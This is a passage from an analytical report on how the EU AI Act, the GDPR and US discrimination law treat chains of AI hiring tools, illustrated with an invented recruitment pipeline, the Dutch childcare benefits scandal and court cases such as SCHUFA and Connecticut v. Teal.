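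The *Better Together* experiments, which Aka and colleagues ran at another recruitment platform, come closer to measuring correction. The first experiment included 1,108 applicants for technical jobs and varied whether recruiters saw the report on a candidate's AI interview. Every recruiter also saw CVs and a score for how well each matched the job. Hiring managers, who did not know which group a candidate was in, passed 46% of those shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted without it. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 percentage points.

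Recruiters with the report chose people with weaker CV scores who showed stronger skills in the interview. They could depart from the CV tool's ranking because they had other evidence. But that evidence was also an AI assessment, so some of them may only have switched from relying on one score to relying on another. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the interviews.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

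When a hiring tool wrongly excludes applicants, the person making the final decision never sees them. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, the risk model referred the people it wrongly suspected to an official, who could in principle have cleared them.

Parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013, the tax authority used a model that had learned from past applications to give new ones a risk score. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores. The model did not itself stop anyone's allowance, so the authority could have said that people made the decisions. (In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as a decision if lenders draw heavily on it.)

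One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials received no information about why an application had scored highly, so they could check a parent's paperwork but not the reason for the suspicion. Paperwork often contains small errors, so officials who examined mainly high-scoring applications would have found plenty. That could make the model seem right, even though the officials could not have known whether other parents' files had fewer errors.

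A small error had severe consequences. Parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the costs often had to repay a whole year's allowance, and some owed tens of thousands of euros.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts, which had upheld the harsh repayment rule for years. The government resigned the following month. In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry again found failures in all three branches of the state.

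The model was only one cause of the scandal. Many families came under suspicion because investigators targeted all the clients of particular childcare agencies, and the repayment rule would have ruined people no matter how officials chose them. The case is therefore poor evidence of how much harm the model did, but much better evidence that human review of every flagged case may still fail to protect people if the reviewer can't see the reason for the flag and the rules allow little leniency.

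### What a reviewer would need

Time is the most obvious requirement and the one that conflicts most with the reason for buying the tools. Wilson and colleagues gave participants about a minute for each qualified candidate because real recruiters often have no more. In the second *Better Together* experiment, 34,493 people applied for one type of job. Aka and colleagues note that recruiters with thousands of candidates have to take shortcuts, such as focusing on those who passed the AI interview.

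Careful review can use up the time that automation saves. Among the people hired remotely in the Philippines, the median wait for an offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one.

The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the step under review. In the invented chain, this could be the original CV instead of the summary. Making it available may not be enough. Reports on the AI interviews in *Better Together* included a link to the video and full transcript, but recruiters typically didn't use it. A company could require recruiters to read the original for a random share of candidates, or to record their own view before seeing the AI's.

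Neither measure helps applicants the tools have already removed, so someone has to look at rejected applications too. Reading all 900 that the invented chain eliminates before the recruiter's step would take 15 hours at a minute each. A random sample of 90 would take an hour and a half. If the tools had wrongly removed one in ten of the 900, the sample would almost certainly reveal the problem, since it would include about nine of those applications. If they had wrongly removed only nine, the sample would have a 39% chance of containing none of them. Sampling can therefore expose a faulty tool without finding every applicant it wrongly rejected.

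Finally, the reviewer must have the power to reopen cases, including those outside the sample. If the sample showed that the parser had lost the job descriptions from two-column CVs, the company would have to correct every affected form and run the search again. Some of the 100 people whose summaries the recruiter had already read might then lose their places, so the review has to happen before the company sends any invitations.

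## How does the EU AI Act classify a step, and a chain of steps?

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies AI systems mainly by the purpose their suppliers state. It bans a few uses, imposes extensive obligations on a longer list of *high-risk* uses, requires openness about some others, and leaves the rest alone. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses and emotion recognition in workplaces among the banned ones.

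The Act allows high-risk systems but imposes duties on the *provider*, which develops and supplies the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) mentions risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration. A company that sells a CV parser therefore has a strong interest in keeping it out of the high-risk class.

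### The list and the exemption

The EU AI Act has two categories of high-risk systems. One covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The other is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, including education, policing and employment. A system used in one of these areas is high-risk under Annex III only if its purpose matches a listed use.

Point 4 of the annex covers employment. Its first part includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular by placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, or evaluating candidates. The second includes systems that monitor performance, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or make decisions about working terms, promotion or dismissal. All five AI tools in the invented chain are for recruitment, so all five start on the list.

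Some can then leave it through the *Article 6(3) exemption*. In the official wording, which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data or finding duplicates.
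- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly, because the conditions are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But under the guidelines, no one separately assesses how dangerous a system is, so a system that meets one condition can be exempt even if some risk remains.

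The legal term "preparatory task" is narrower than "preparatory step". The invented parser is a preparatory step because it gives no score or recommendation. To count as a preparatory task, it must also have very little potential to affect the assessment that follows.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like people's performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Using facts like age or height to predict who will do a job well is profiling, though simply grouping people by them need not be. This exclusion probably covers most tools that score applicants, and it can also cover tools that evaluate the employer's own staff. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses its exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters who made them.

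The recruiter and the manager in the invented chain don't change the classification of the tools they use. According to the Commission, a provider can cite human involvement as evidence that a tool's task is narrow or preparatory, but can't exempt a tool just by requiring a person to approve its output.

### Who makes the classification

The provider classifies its own system. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before it supplies the system, and enter the system in a public EU database. The Commission says the written assessment should describe the system's intended purpose, why the system is on the list, which condition applies and why there is no profiling. The Commission does not ask which other systems customers will connect to the provider's system.

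A national authority can request the assessment, reclassify the system and order the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. A parser vendor that honestly considered its product exempt would not face this fine, even if the authority disagreed.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration of exempt systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, instead keeps registration because it "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But providers no longer have to include a short summary of why the system is exempt or a list of the countries where it is available, both of which were in the original requirements, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*. An employer that looks up its parser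 will see which condition the provider relies on, but will have to ask the provider why it applies.

### The delay and the systems it leaves out

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

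Many tools will remain exempt even after that date. A provider that lawfully supplied at least one copy of a system before the rules start can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. An employer could therefore buy an old parser in 2029 and use it without the rules applying. Systems meant for public authorities, such as the Barcelona employment agency, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

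If a company connects four old tools in 2028, each may be within this grace period even though the combination is new. The amended Act does not specify whether an authority should treat the combination as a system of its own, which would bring it under the rules.

Another amendment could help employers examine their chains. Providers and deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias in AI systems outside the high-risk class, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not work. They are not required to look for bias, and they may not share the sensitive data with other parties. The invented company could match applicants' ethnicity against the list of people who passed each tool, but it could not send that information to the parser's vendor and ask for an explanation.

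### What the exemption assumes

Applying the four conditions requires dividing a decision into tasks. This works fairly well for the invented chain, where each row of the table is a separate tool, but less well for an AI agent that chooses its steps as it goes. Even in the chain, the divisions are partly a commercial choice. A vendor could sell searching and ranking as one product or two, and the same applicants would reach the recruiter.

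The exemption also assumes that someone can judge each task's influence in isolation. There are strong mathematical reasons to doubt this, because tools that pass when tested separately can fail when used in a chain.

Finally, the provider has to know how customers will use the system, because it classifies the system before supplying it. A parser vendor can safely assume that customers will search the resulting database, but it can't know whether ten people will apply or 1,000, or whether a recruiter will open the original CVs. These facts determine whether anyone misses an interview because of the parser's mistakes.

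The Commission's draft guidelines partly address the problem of judging each task separately, by treating some combinations of tasks as one system. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a deadline of 2 February. Consultation was due to stay open until 23 July, according to its page for businesses, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. No final text had appeared by early December, although in its guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the software vendor Secure Privacy expected one by the end of the year.

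### Similar tools on opposite sides of the line

The Commission illustrates its interpretation with dozens of examples. Several pairs involve much the same part of working life.

| Activity | Not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Handling CVs | Organises them in a database that recruiters can search | Finds people who match a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist |
| Checking backgrounds | Confirms a licence against an official register | Combines records and online activity into a risk score |
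| Interviews | Finds times that suit both sides | Scores answers to determine who gets an interview |
| Job descriptions | Writes up requirements set by a recruiter | Works out the required skills itself |
| Shifts | Uses the availability that workers have entered | Uses punctuality, ratings or refused shifts |

The tools in the middle column generally record or arrange facts, while those in the right column judge people or determine who can get work. A tool can be high-risk even if it doesn't make the final decision. According to the Commission, it is enough that the tool "appreciably influences" the process, for example by producing a shortlist or putting some applicants first.

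A shift scheduler's classification can depend on which data about workers it uses. In the Commission's example, a retailer's scheduler ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts, refusals and ratings, and gives the best performers the most important shifts. This scheduler is high-risk because workers with low ranks may get fewer hours and less pay. A scheduler that relies only on workers' stated availability falls outside Annex III altogether, so its provider doesn't need to register it. The Commission regards availability as a neutral fact about whether someone can do the work, not as a personal trait.

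But the same fact can be recorded as either availability or behaviour. When a father can't work on Sundays, the system records his availability if he says so in advance, but his behaviour if he instead refuses three Sunday shifts. An employer could therefore move its scheduler out of the high-risk class by changing the form that workers fill in. This would help some workers, because a refusal would no longer lower their rank, but not those who get fewer hours because they are available less often.

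### The five tools, one at a time

Two of the exempt examples closely match the invented parser. One organises the information in CVs, and the other flags incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them. Neither example addresses what happens to applicants who never send a corrected form, and the invented chain has up to 200 of them.

The credential check is harder to classify. In the Commission's example, the tool reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff follow up any problem. The invented check removes 100 applicants without anyone looking at them, so it does more than confirm a fact and would probably not be exempt. The company could fix this by sending failed checks to a recruiter. The classification may therefore depend on one setting, which the employer rather than the provider may control.

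The search would probably be high-risk if it uses AI. The Commission classifies a tool as high-risk when it searches CV databases by a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist, although the Act's introductory text lists "searching" among preparatory tasks. Presumably the difference is between retrieving files and choosing people, and a search chooses people when it sorts 700 applicants and displays the first 100.

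The Act may not cover a plain keyword search, because it applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs. It could regulate a search by meaning but not a keyword search, even though the keyword search overlooked far more of the qualified people in the simulation described earlier.

None of the Commission's hiring examples covers AI summaries. The Commission says that software which displays an applicant's "unaltered employment history" may fall outside the rules, and that a tool which gives a specific recommendation or evaluation is not preparatory. A tool that explains how a candidate suits the job, as in the experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, would therefore probably be high-risk. A summary that only selects facts falls between these two cases, because leaving out a project alters the history the recruiter sees.

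The scheduling tool matches an exempt example almost exactly, though whether scheduling is harmless depends on the slots it offers.

Even if an authority assessed each tool separately, the search, which eliminates the most applicants, would probably be high-risk if it uses AI. The rules on combined systems matter most for the parser and the credential check, and for chains where no single tool ranks or shortlists anyone.

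### When several tools count as one system

Under paragraph 75 of the Commission's draft, several AI systems count as one if they form part of a more complex system and their "combined intended purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision". The Commission says this prevents suppliers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts. It applies the same principle to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions.

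Exemptions for individual parts then no longer apply. According to paragraph 90, a tool that performs a narrow procedural task is still high-risk if it belongs to such a combination.

Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can stay exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or supply outputs that materially influence how someone examines an individual case. A function that is separable, operates independently and doesn't contribute to a high-risk purpose falls outside the rules altogether. A provider has to register an exempt system, but not one that falls outside the rules.

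Being able to switch a tool off or buy it separately therefore isn't enough. The company could replace its parser, but the search would still depend on what the new parser wrote to the database.

### The chain from one supplier

Suppose the invented company buys all five tools as a single hiring package. The package is meant to help select applicants, and one part ranks them, which almost certainly involves profiling. If the package is one AI system, the Act rules out an exemption. The Commission's draft adds that the supplier can't avoid this by describing the parts as separate modules.

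The parser then becomes part of a high-risk system because it supplies the text that the search ranks. So a supplier responsible for the whole package would have to manage the risk that the parser misreads a two-column CV and the search then fails to find it.

The scheduling module might remain exempt if it only compares calendars. But it would be much harder to call separable if it gave the best times to the highest-ranked candidates.

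### The same chain from four suppliers

Now suppose the company buys the parser, the credential check and the scheduling tool from three vendors, and a database with built-in search and summaries from a fourth, then connects them. Each vendor has described its product accurately, and none planned this combination.

| Tool | Applicants eliminated | Judged alone | One supplier's package | Four suppliers |
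|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV parser | 200 | Exempt | High-risk | Unclear |
| Credential check | 100 | Exempt if staff handle failures | High-risk | Unclear |
| AI database search | 600 | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| AI summaries | 0 | High-risk if they assess candidates | High-risk | High-risk, as part of the database product |
| Scheduling tool | 10 | Exempt | Exempt if separable | Exempt |

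No court or authority has ruled on such a chain, so the table shows only the most likely results under the draft.

Read literally, paragraph 90 makes the parser high-risk, because its output and the search's results together affect who reaches the recruiter. But the parser's provider classified it before the company bought it. Another customer might use the same parser and still read every CV. It would be strange for the parser to be high-risk for the company but exempt for that customer, when the provider may not know how either uses it.

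Lawyers disagree about how far the rule extends. In *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) interpret the rule as applying where the supplier intends the combined influence, and accept that genuinely separable parts can stay separate. Gowling WLG interprets it more broadly in *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, extending responsibility to the full system.

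The narrower interpretation fits the Act better, because classification depends on *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends for a system. The Commission determines that purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The words "or joint outputs" point towards a test based on effects, but they follow a requirement that the tools form part of a more complex AI system. Four products that an employer bought over several years may not meet that requirement.

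If so, the rule works well when a supplier splits a system on purpose but poorly when a company builds a chain by accident, which is probably more common.

However, if the parser's website advertises that it improves results from popular ranking tools, use with those tools becomes part of the parser's purpose. The Commission similarly treats a general-purpose AI system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Forbidding use in hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertisements show recruiters using the system.

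Different authorities may also supervise different parts of the chain. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on, while national authorities generally supervise the rest. If the company that developed the language model also sells the database product, the AI Office would oversee the search and summaries, and a national authority would oversee the parser and the employer.

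### The employer as provider

Only the employer knows the whole four-supplier chain. The Act normally treats an employer as a deployer, but an employer can also be a provider. The definition of a provider, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*, includes anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The system can be for the company's own use.

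It is unclear whether connecting four products counts as developing a fifth. If the company's engineers wrote software that passed each application through every tool and produced a list for the recruiter, an authority could plausibly say they had developed a system. The case would be weaker if an assistant downloaded a spreadsheet from one tool and uploaded it to the next, even though applicants could get identical results either way.

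Article 25 offers another way to make the employer responsible. As the Commission explains, a company takes on a provider's obligations if it:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk; or
- changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these would cover a company that used a general chatbot to rank applicants when the chatbot's provider had clearly excluded hiring. It might also cover the credential check, if its provider meant staff to review failed checks but the company rejected those applicants automatically. It fits the parser badly, because the company uses the parser to organise CVs, as its provider intended, and only what happens to the output has changed. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which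 could settle the point.

The 2026 amendments specify what the original provider must do when a customer becomes the new provider under Article 25. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The invented company would need this help to find out which CV layouts the parser can't read. The European Union also added fines for providers that don't cooperate.

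But an original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A parser vendor could easily add such a sentence to its documents. The employer might then be responsible for the whole chain but have no right under that rule to the information it needs.

Another part of Article 25 would give the employer some help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This part does not include the exception for vendors that forbid high-risk use. A vendor that never wanted its parser in a high-risk system might still refuse to sign, and the employer would then have to look for another parser.

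Employers have an incentive to avoid all this by buying tools separately and connecting them as loosely as possible. It would be unfortunate if the law rewarded companies for knowing less about how their own chains work.

### How much influence is material?

Both the exemption and the rule on combined systems depend on whether a tool "materially influences" a decision. According to the Act's introductory text, a system without material influence does not affect the substance, and therefore the outcome, of decision-making. The Commission also refers to tools that "meaningfully" affect selection or play a "decisive" role. These words suggest quite different thresholds, and the Commission does not quantify any of them.

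For preparatory tasks, it says the decisive factor is the task's role in the process and its "proximity to the final human decision". Proximity is a poor guide to a tool's effect in a chain that works by removing people. The parser, which is furthest from the manager's decision, eliminates 200 people, while the scheduling tool, which is closest, eliminates ten.

A better measure would be how many applicants get a different result when the tool's output changes, as in the test described earlier. Someone would still have to decide how many changed results make the tool's influence material. If different summaries changed four of the recruiter's 100 decisions, a lawyer for the vendor could call the influence slight, even though the wording would have changed the result for four applicants.

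The provider also couldn't run this test alone, since the result depends on the employer's other tools, but it could test its parser with several common search products and report the range of results. The Commission's list of what an assessment should contain doesn't include this.

The draft is also inconsistent about whether a system's effects matter. The Commission says in the general part that there is no separate assessment of risk beyond the four conditions, but it says in the discussion of recruitment that examining a system's potential impact on people's careers, or the risk of discrimination, is "key" to deciding whether a condition applies. A vendor following the first passage might describe only the parser's task, while one following the second would have to find out what happened to applicants.

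### Would a broad reading catch harmless tools?

An employer that uses a high-risk tool to rank applicants probably also uses software that converts files, removes duplicate applications, sends acknowledgements and books rooms. Many of these programs pass information to one another. If every connection made a program part of the high-risk system, suppliers of simple tools would face obligations designed for tools that evaluate people. Some might stop selling to employers, and small vendors would be least able to afford the paperwork.

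The Commission's text supports this objection. The Commission says that the Act covers only a limited set of uses, to avoid unnecessary burdens for most AI systems in the listed areas. It also accepts that exempt systems may pose some risk. Above all, an exemption for procedural tasks would cover almost nothing if it disappeared whenever the task served a larger procedure, because serving larger procedures is the purpose of such tasks. For example, a company organises CVs in a database so that someone can select candidates from it.

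The draft stops short of the broadest possible reading, against which the objection is sound. A tool that sends acknowledgements passes nothing to the ranking tool, so it is separable. If only people search a parser's database, the parser isn't part of a combination of AI systems and keeps its exemption. Treating several tools as one system should also mean one risk assessment for the whole, not a full set of documents for each part.

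Still, the distinction between people and AI doesn't correspond very well to harm. If the parser loses an applicant's job description, the applicant is just as hard to find with a simple search box as with an AI search. Yet the exemption would apply with the search box but not with the AI search.

A better test would be whether a tool's errors can change who advances in the chain where it operates. File conversion that preserves every word would then stay exempt even inside a high-risk package, while a parser that often loses job descriptions would not, regardless of who did the searching. Vendors would have less certainty, because they can describe a task much more easily than they can predict its effects in a customer's chain.

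### What a non-binding text can do

The guidelines will not be binding even when final. The Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* still expects national authorities to follow the guidelines, and Jones Day expects them to become a benchmark. Most providers will probably comply with their regulator's interpretation, because challenging it would risk a fine and years in court.

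A provider that did go to court over the four-supplier chain would have a reasonable argument, because Article 6(3) refers to the task that "an AI system" performs and contains no rule about separate systems that a customer combines. The European Union amended other parts of Article 6 in July 2026, two months after the Commission published its draft, and did not add such a rule. The Commission could argue that exceptions to protective rules should be read narrowly, and that suppliers could otherwise avoid the Act by selling one product in pieces. That argument is strong against a supplier that splits its own product, but much weaker against four vendors that don't know about each other.

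The Act also lets the Commission modify the four conditions, or add new ones, through a delegated act, which is binding secondary legislation. The Commission could use this power to specify when a tool loses its exemption because of the systems around it, and what the provider must find out about those systems first.

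## How have other laws decided which step is the decision?

Under the EU AI Act, a supplier classifies its tool before any applicant has used it. Most other laws apply later, when someone has lost a loan, a promotion or a job and a court must decide what they can challenge. Some judges have treated an early step as the decision. Others have required every step to be defensible on its own, and several recent laws cover a tool only if it has enough influence on the decision. Each approach leads to a different result for the hypothetical hiring chain.

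### A score that counts as a decision

A lender in Germany turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions. Any vendor in the invented chain could also say that it only supplies information and its customers decide.

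Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether a credit score was such a decision or whether only the bank had made one. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first chance to interpret the article.

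The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the figure by automated profiling, so the remaining issue was how much the score affected the loan. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a decision.

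A good SCHUFA score couldn't guarantee anyone a loan, since a bank could still refuse a customer with an excellent one. The score counted as a decision because a bad one nearly always prevented a loan. Similarly, an early step in a hiring chain can rule applicants out even though it can't get them hired.

The Court also worried that treating the score as only a "preparatory act", and the bank's refusal as the sole decision, would leave a gap in protection. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The AI Act's Article 6(3) exemption, by contrast, treats preparatory tasks more leniently.

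Once a score counts as a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that these obligations fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

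In the invented chain, the credential check fits the judgment most easily. It rejects 100 people without anyone looking at them, and the GDPR's introductory text gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. The search probably fits too, because the recruiter relies completely on its ranking for the 600 people outside the first 100. The parser is a weaker case because it copies information without evaluating anyone, and an applicant can send back a corrected form.

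The summaries are the hardest to classify. A recruiter who reads nothing else draws strongly on them, but a summary that only lists facts doesn't point towards a yes or a no. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the automated decisions* notes that a score may fall outside Article 22 if the company using it relies heavily on other factors. The Court didn't say how much reliance on other factors is enough, so an employer could make this argument for any tool whose output a person sees.

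Unlike SCHUFA, which decides for itself how to score people, a vendor that processes CVs on an employer's instructions usually doesn't make such decisions for itself. So most of the obligations in the invented chain would fall on the employer, which may know as little about the parser as the bank knew about the score.

The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised the scoring, as the law firm Michalsons explains. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what companies must explain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to understand which of her data the system had used and how, and that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show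 the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, separately from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026. Under the proposal, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make it easier for employers to justify automated rejections. The proposal doesn't define "decision", so the broad meaning from SCHUFA would presumably still apply.

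### A fair total does not excuse an unfair step

Four Black employees of a Connecticut state agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the job, they had to pass a written test, and they failed it. They sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982).

About a month before the trial, the state promoted some of the people who had passed. It promoted Black candidates at a much higher rate than White ones.

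| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promotion after passing | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Whole process | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence. The Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to limit or classify people in ways that would deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race or sex. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that the four employees had a right to compete on job-related criteria, and that promoting other Black people did nothing for them. The state would therefore have to show that its test measured skills a supervisor needs.

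The four employees had no evidence that anyone had treated them personally worse because of race, and their case rested on the group's pass rates on the test. Justice Powell's dissent made the serious argument that if they relied on the group's figures at one stage, they couldn't stop the state from relying on the group's figures at the end, where Black candidates had done better.

Powell is right that the group did well overall, and the product rule gives the same answer. But the group's overall result doesn't show whether an arbitrary barrier stopped a particular person.

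Powell also pointed out that an employer could get around the ruling by making the test one factor in a single overall decision instead of a separate hurdle, because then only the overall result would count. *Teal* may therefore reward combining steps, whereas under the AI Act a company may gain by splitting a system into pieces.

### The bottom-line provision

The US guidelines on hiring tests, which contain the four-fifths rule, take a position closer to Powell's. If the whole selection process has no adverse impact, enforcement agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine each component, or take action over a single component. The EEOC lists two main exceptions, which are procedures that help to continue job assignments caused by past discrimination and procedures that courts have already found unrelated to similar jobs, such as a height requirement or a rule against hiring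 anyone with an arrest record.

This policy covers how agencies spend their time and doesn't limit what an individual can sue over. The Supreme Court relied on that distinction in *Teal*, noting that the agencies had said a rejected candidate could still go to court.

The invented company ends with an impact ratio of 1, so an agency that followed the provision would normally go no further. A woman whose CV the parser couldn't read could still sue. If a judge accepted the parser's statistically significant gap as adverse impact, the company would have to explain how a CV's layout relates to the job.

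### When every step passes and the total fails

In *Teal*, one step was bad but the overall result was good. A chain of good steps can also produce a bad overall result, and US law is less helpful in that case.

When Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it required people who sue to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity. But if they can show that the elements of an employer's process are "not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the whole process as one practice. The sponsors gave the example of minimum height and weight rules used together to measure strength.

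An applicant could argue that the parser and the search are inseparable in this sense, because the search can find only the words that the parser recorded. The company would reply that it bought them from different vendors and can count who passes each. A company with good records could therefore more easily insist that an applicant pick one tool to challenge. But if an employer keeps no data on adverse impact and employs unusually few people from some group, the EEOC guidelines allow agencies to infer that its process has an adverse impact.

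Under the guidelines, an employer whose total selection process has an adverse impact should evaluate its components. The guidelines don't clearly cover what follows if every component passes. The requirement to keep evidence of validity applies to a component that has an adverse impact itself, and in this case none does. But the guidelines' definition of a selection procedure includes a combination of measures, so an agency could treat the whole chain as the procedure and ask the employer to justify the chain.

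For a large employer, the problem may be smaller than the four-fifths rule makes it look, because a test of statistical significance can flag a step that passes the rule. In the invented chain, by the time the recruiter sends invitations, women have got through at 0.64 times the men's rate, which fails the rule. But that figure rests on 28 men and 12 women, and the gap is about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The parser passes the rule, but its gap is 3.2 standard errors, so a lawyer would have stronger evidence against the parser than against the process as a whole.

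A small employer's applicants have no such alternative, because with few applicants neither the separate steps nor the total would show a significant gap.

### What has happened to federal enforcement since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability, the legal theory behind *Teal*, "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then decided to stop investigations based on the theory, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The agency's only Democratic commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain biases.

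The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026) that disparate-impact liability is constitutional only as a way of detecting practices that are probably intentional discrimination. It reasoned that almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer that can be liable for that alone has a reason to adjust its hiring by race, which is itself discrimination. The Office's example is New Haven, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done better.

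Three requirements follow, and each would make it harder to challenge a chain:

- The employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Selection procedures are presumed to be related to the job.
- The person suing must prove that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, "not external factors or other employer practices".
- They must also identify an alternative that has less adverse impact and serves the employer equally well, including on cost.

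Whether a practice meets the first requirement depends largely on how it is described. Using a parser to organise 1,000 CVs is obviously rational, but rejecting people because their CVs have two columns is not. The third requirement might be easier to meet for a parser than for most tools, since some parsers recover far more information than others. However, no one has published evidence that a better parser narrows the gaps between groups.

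The second requirement is the most serious obstacle for a chain. When the search misses applicants because the parser made errors, the company's lawyers could say that the search worked properly and that another practice caused the disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel has a fair practical reason to ask for a specific practice, because otherwise the employer doesn't know what to justify. That reason is less convincing when the employer chose the combination of steps and the applicant has never seen it.

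Treating the liability as a means of detecting intent also leaves out chains that nobody planned, as a rule against evasion would.

The opinion binds neither judges nor private litigants, and Crowell & Moring advise that employers can still lose disparate-impact cases. Epstein Becker Green likewise say that the opinion is not an obituary. The Supreme Court hasn't overruled *Teal*, and the 1991 amendments remain in force. (The Justice Department argued for the employer's side in *Teal* too, while the EEOC declined to join its brief.)

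The federal government's personnel office has since moved in the same direction, removing references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations effective 31 July 2026. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, federal agencies must still use job-related procedures, and the change has limited practical effect on private employers. The EEOC's plan to rescind the guidelines is still pending.

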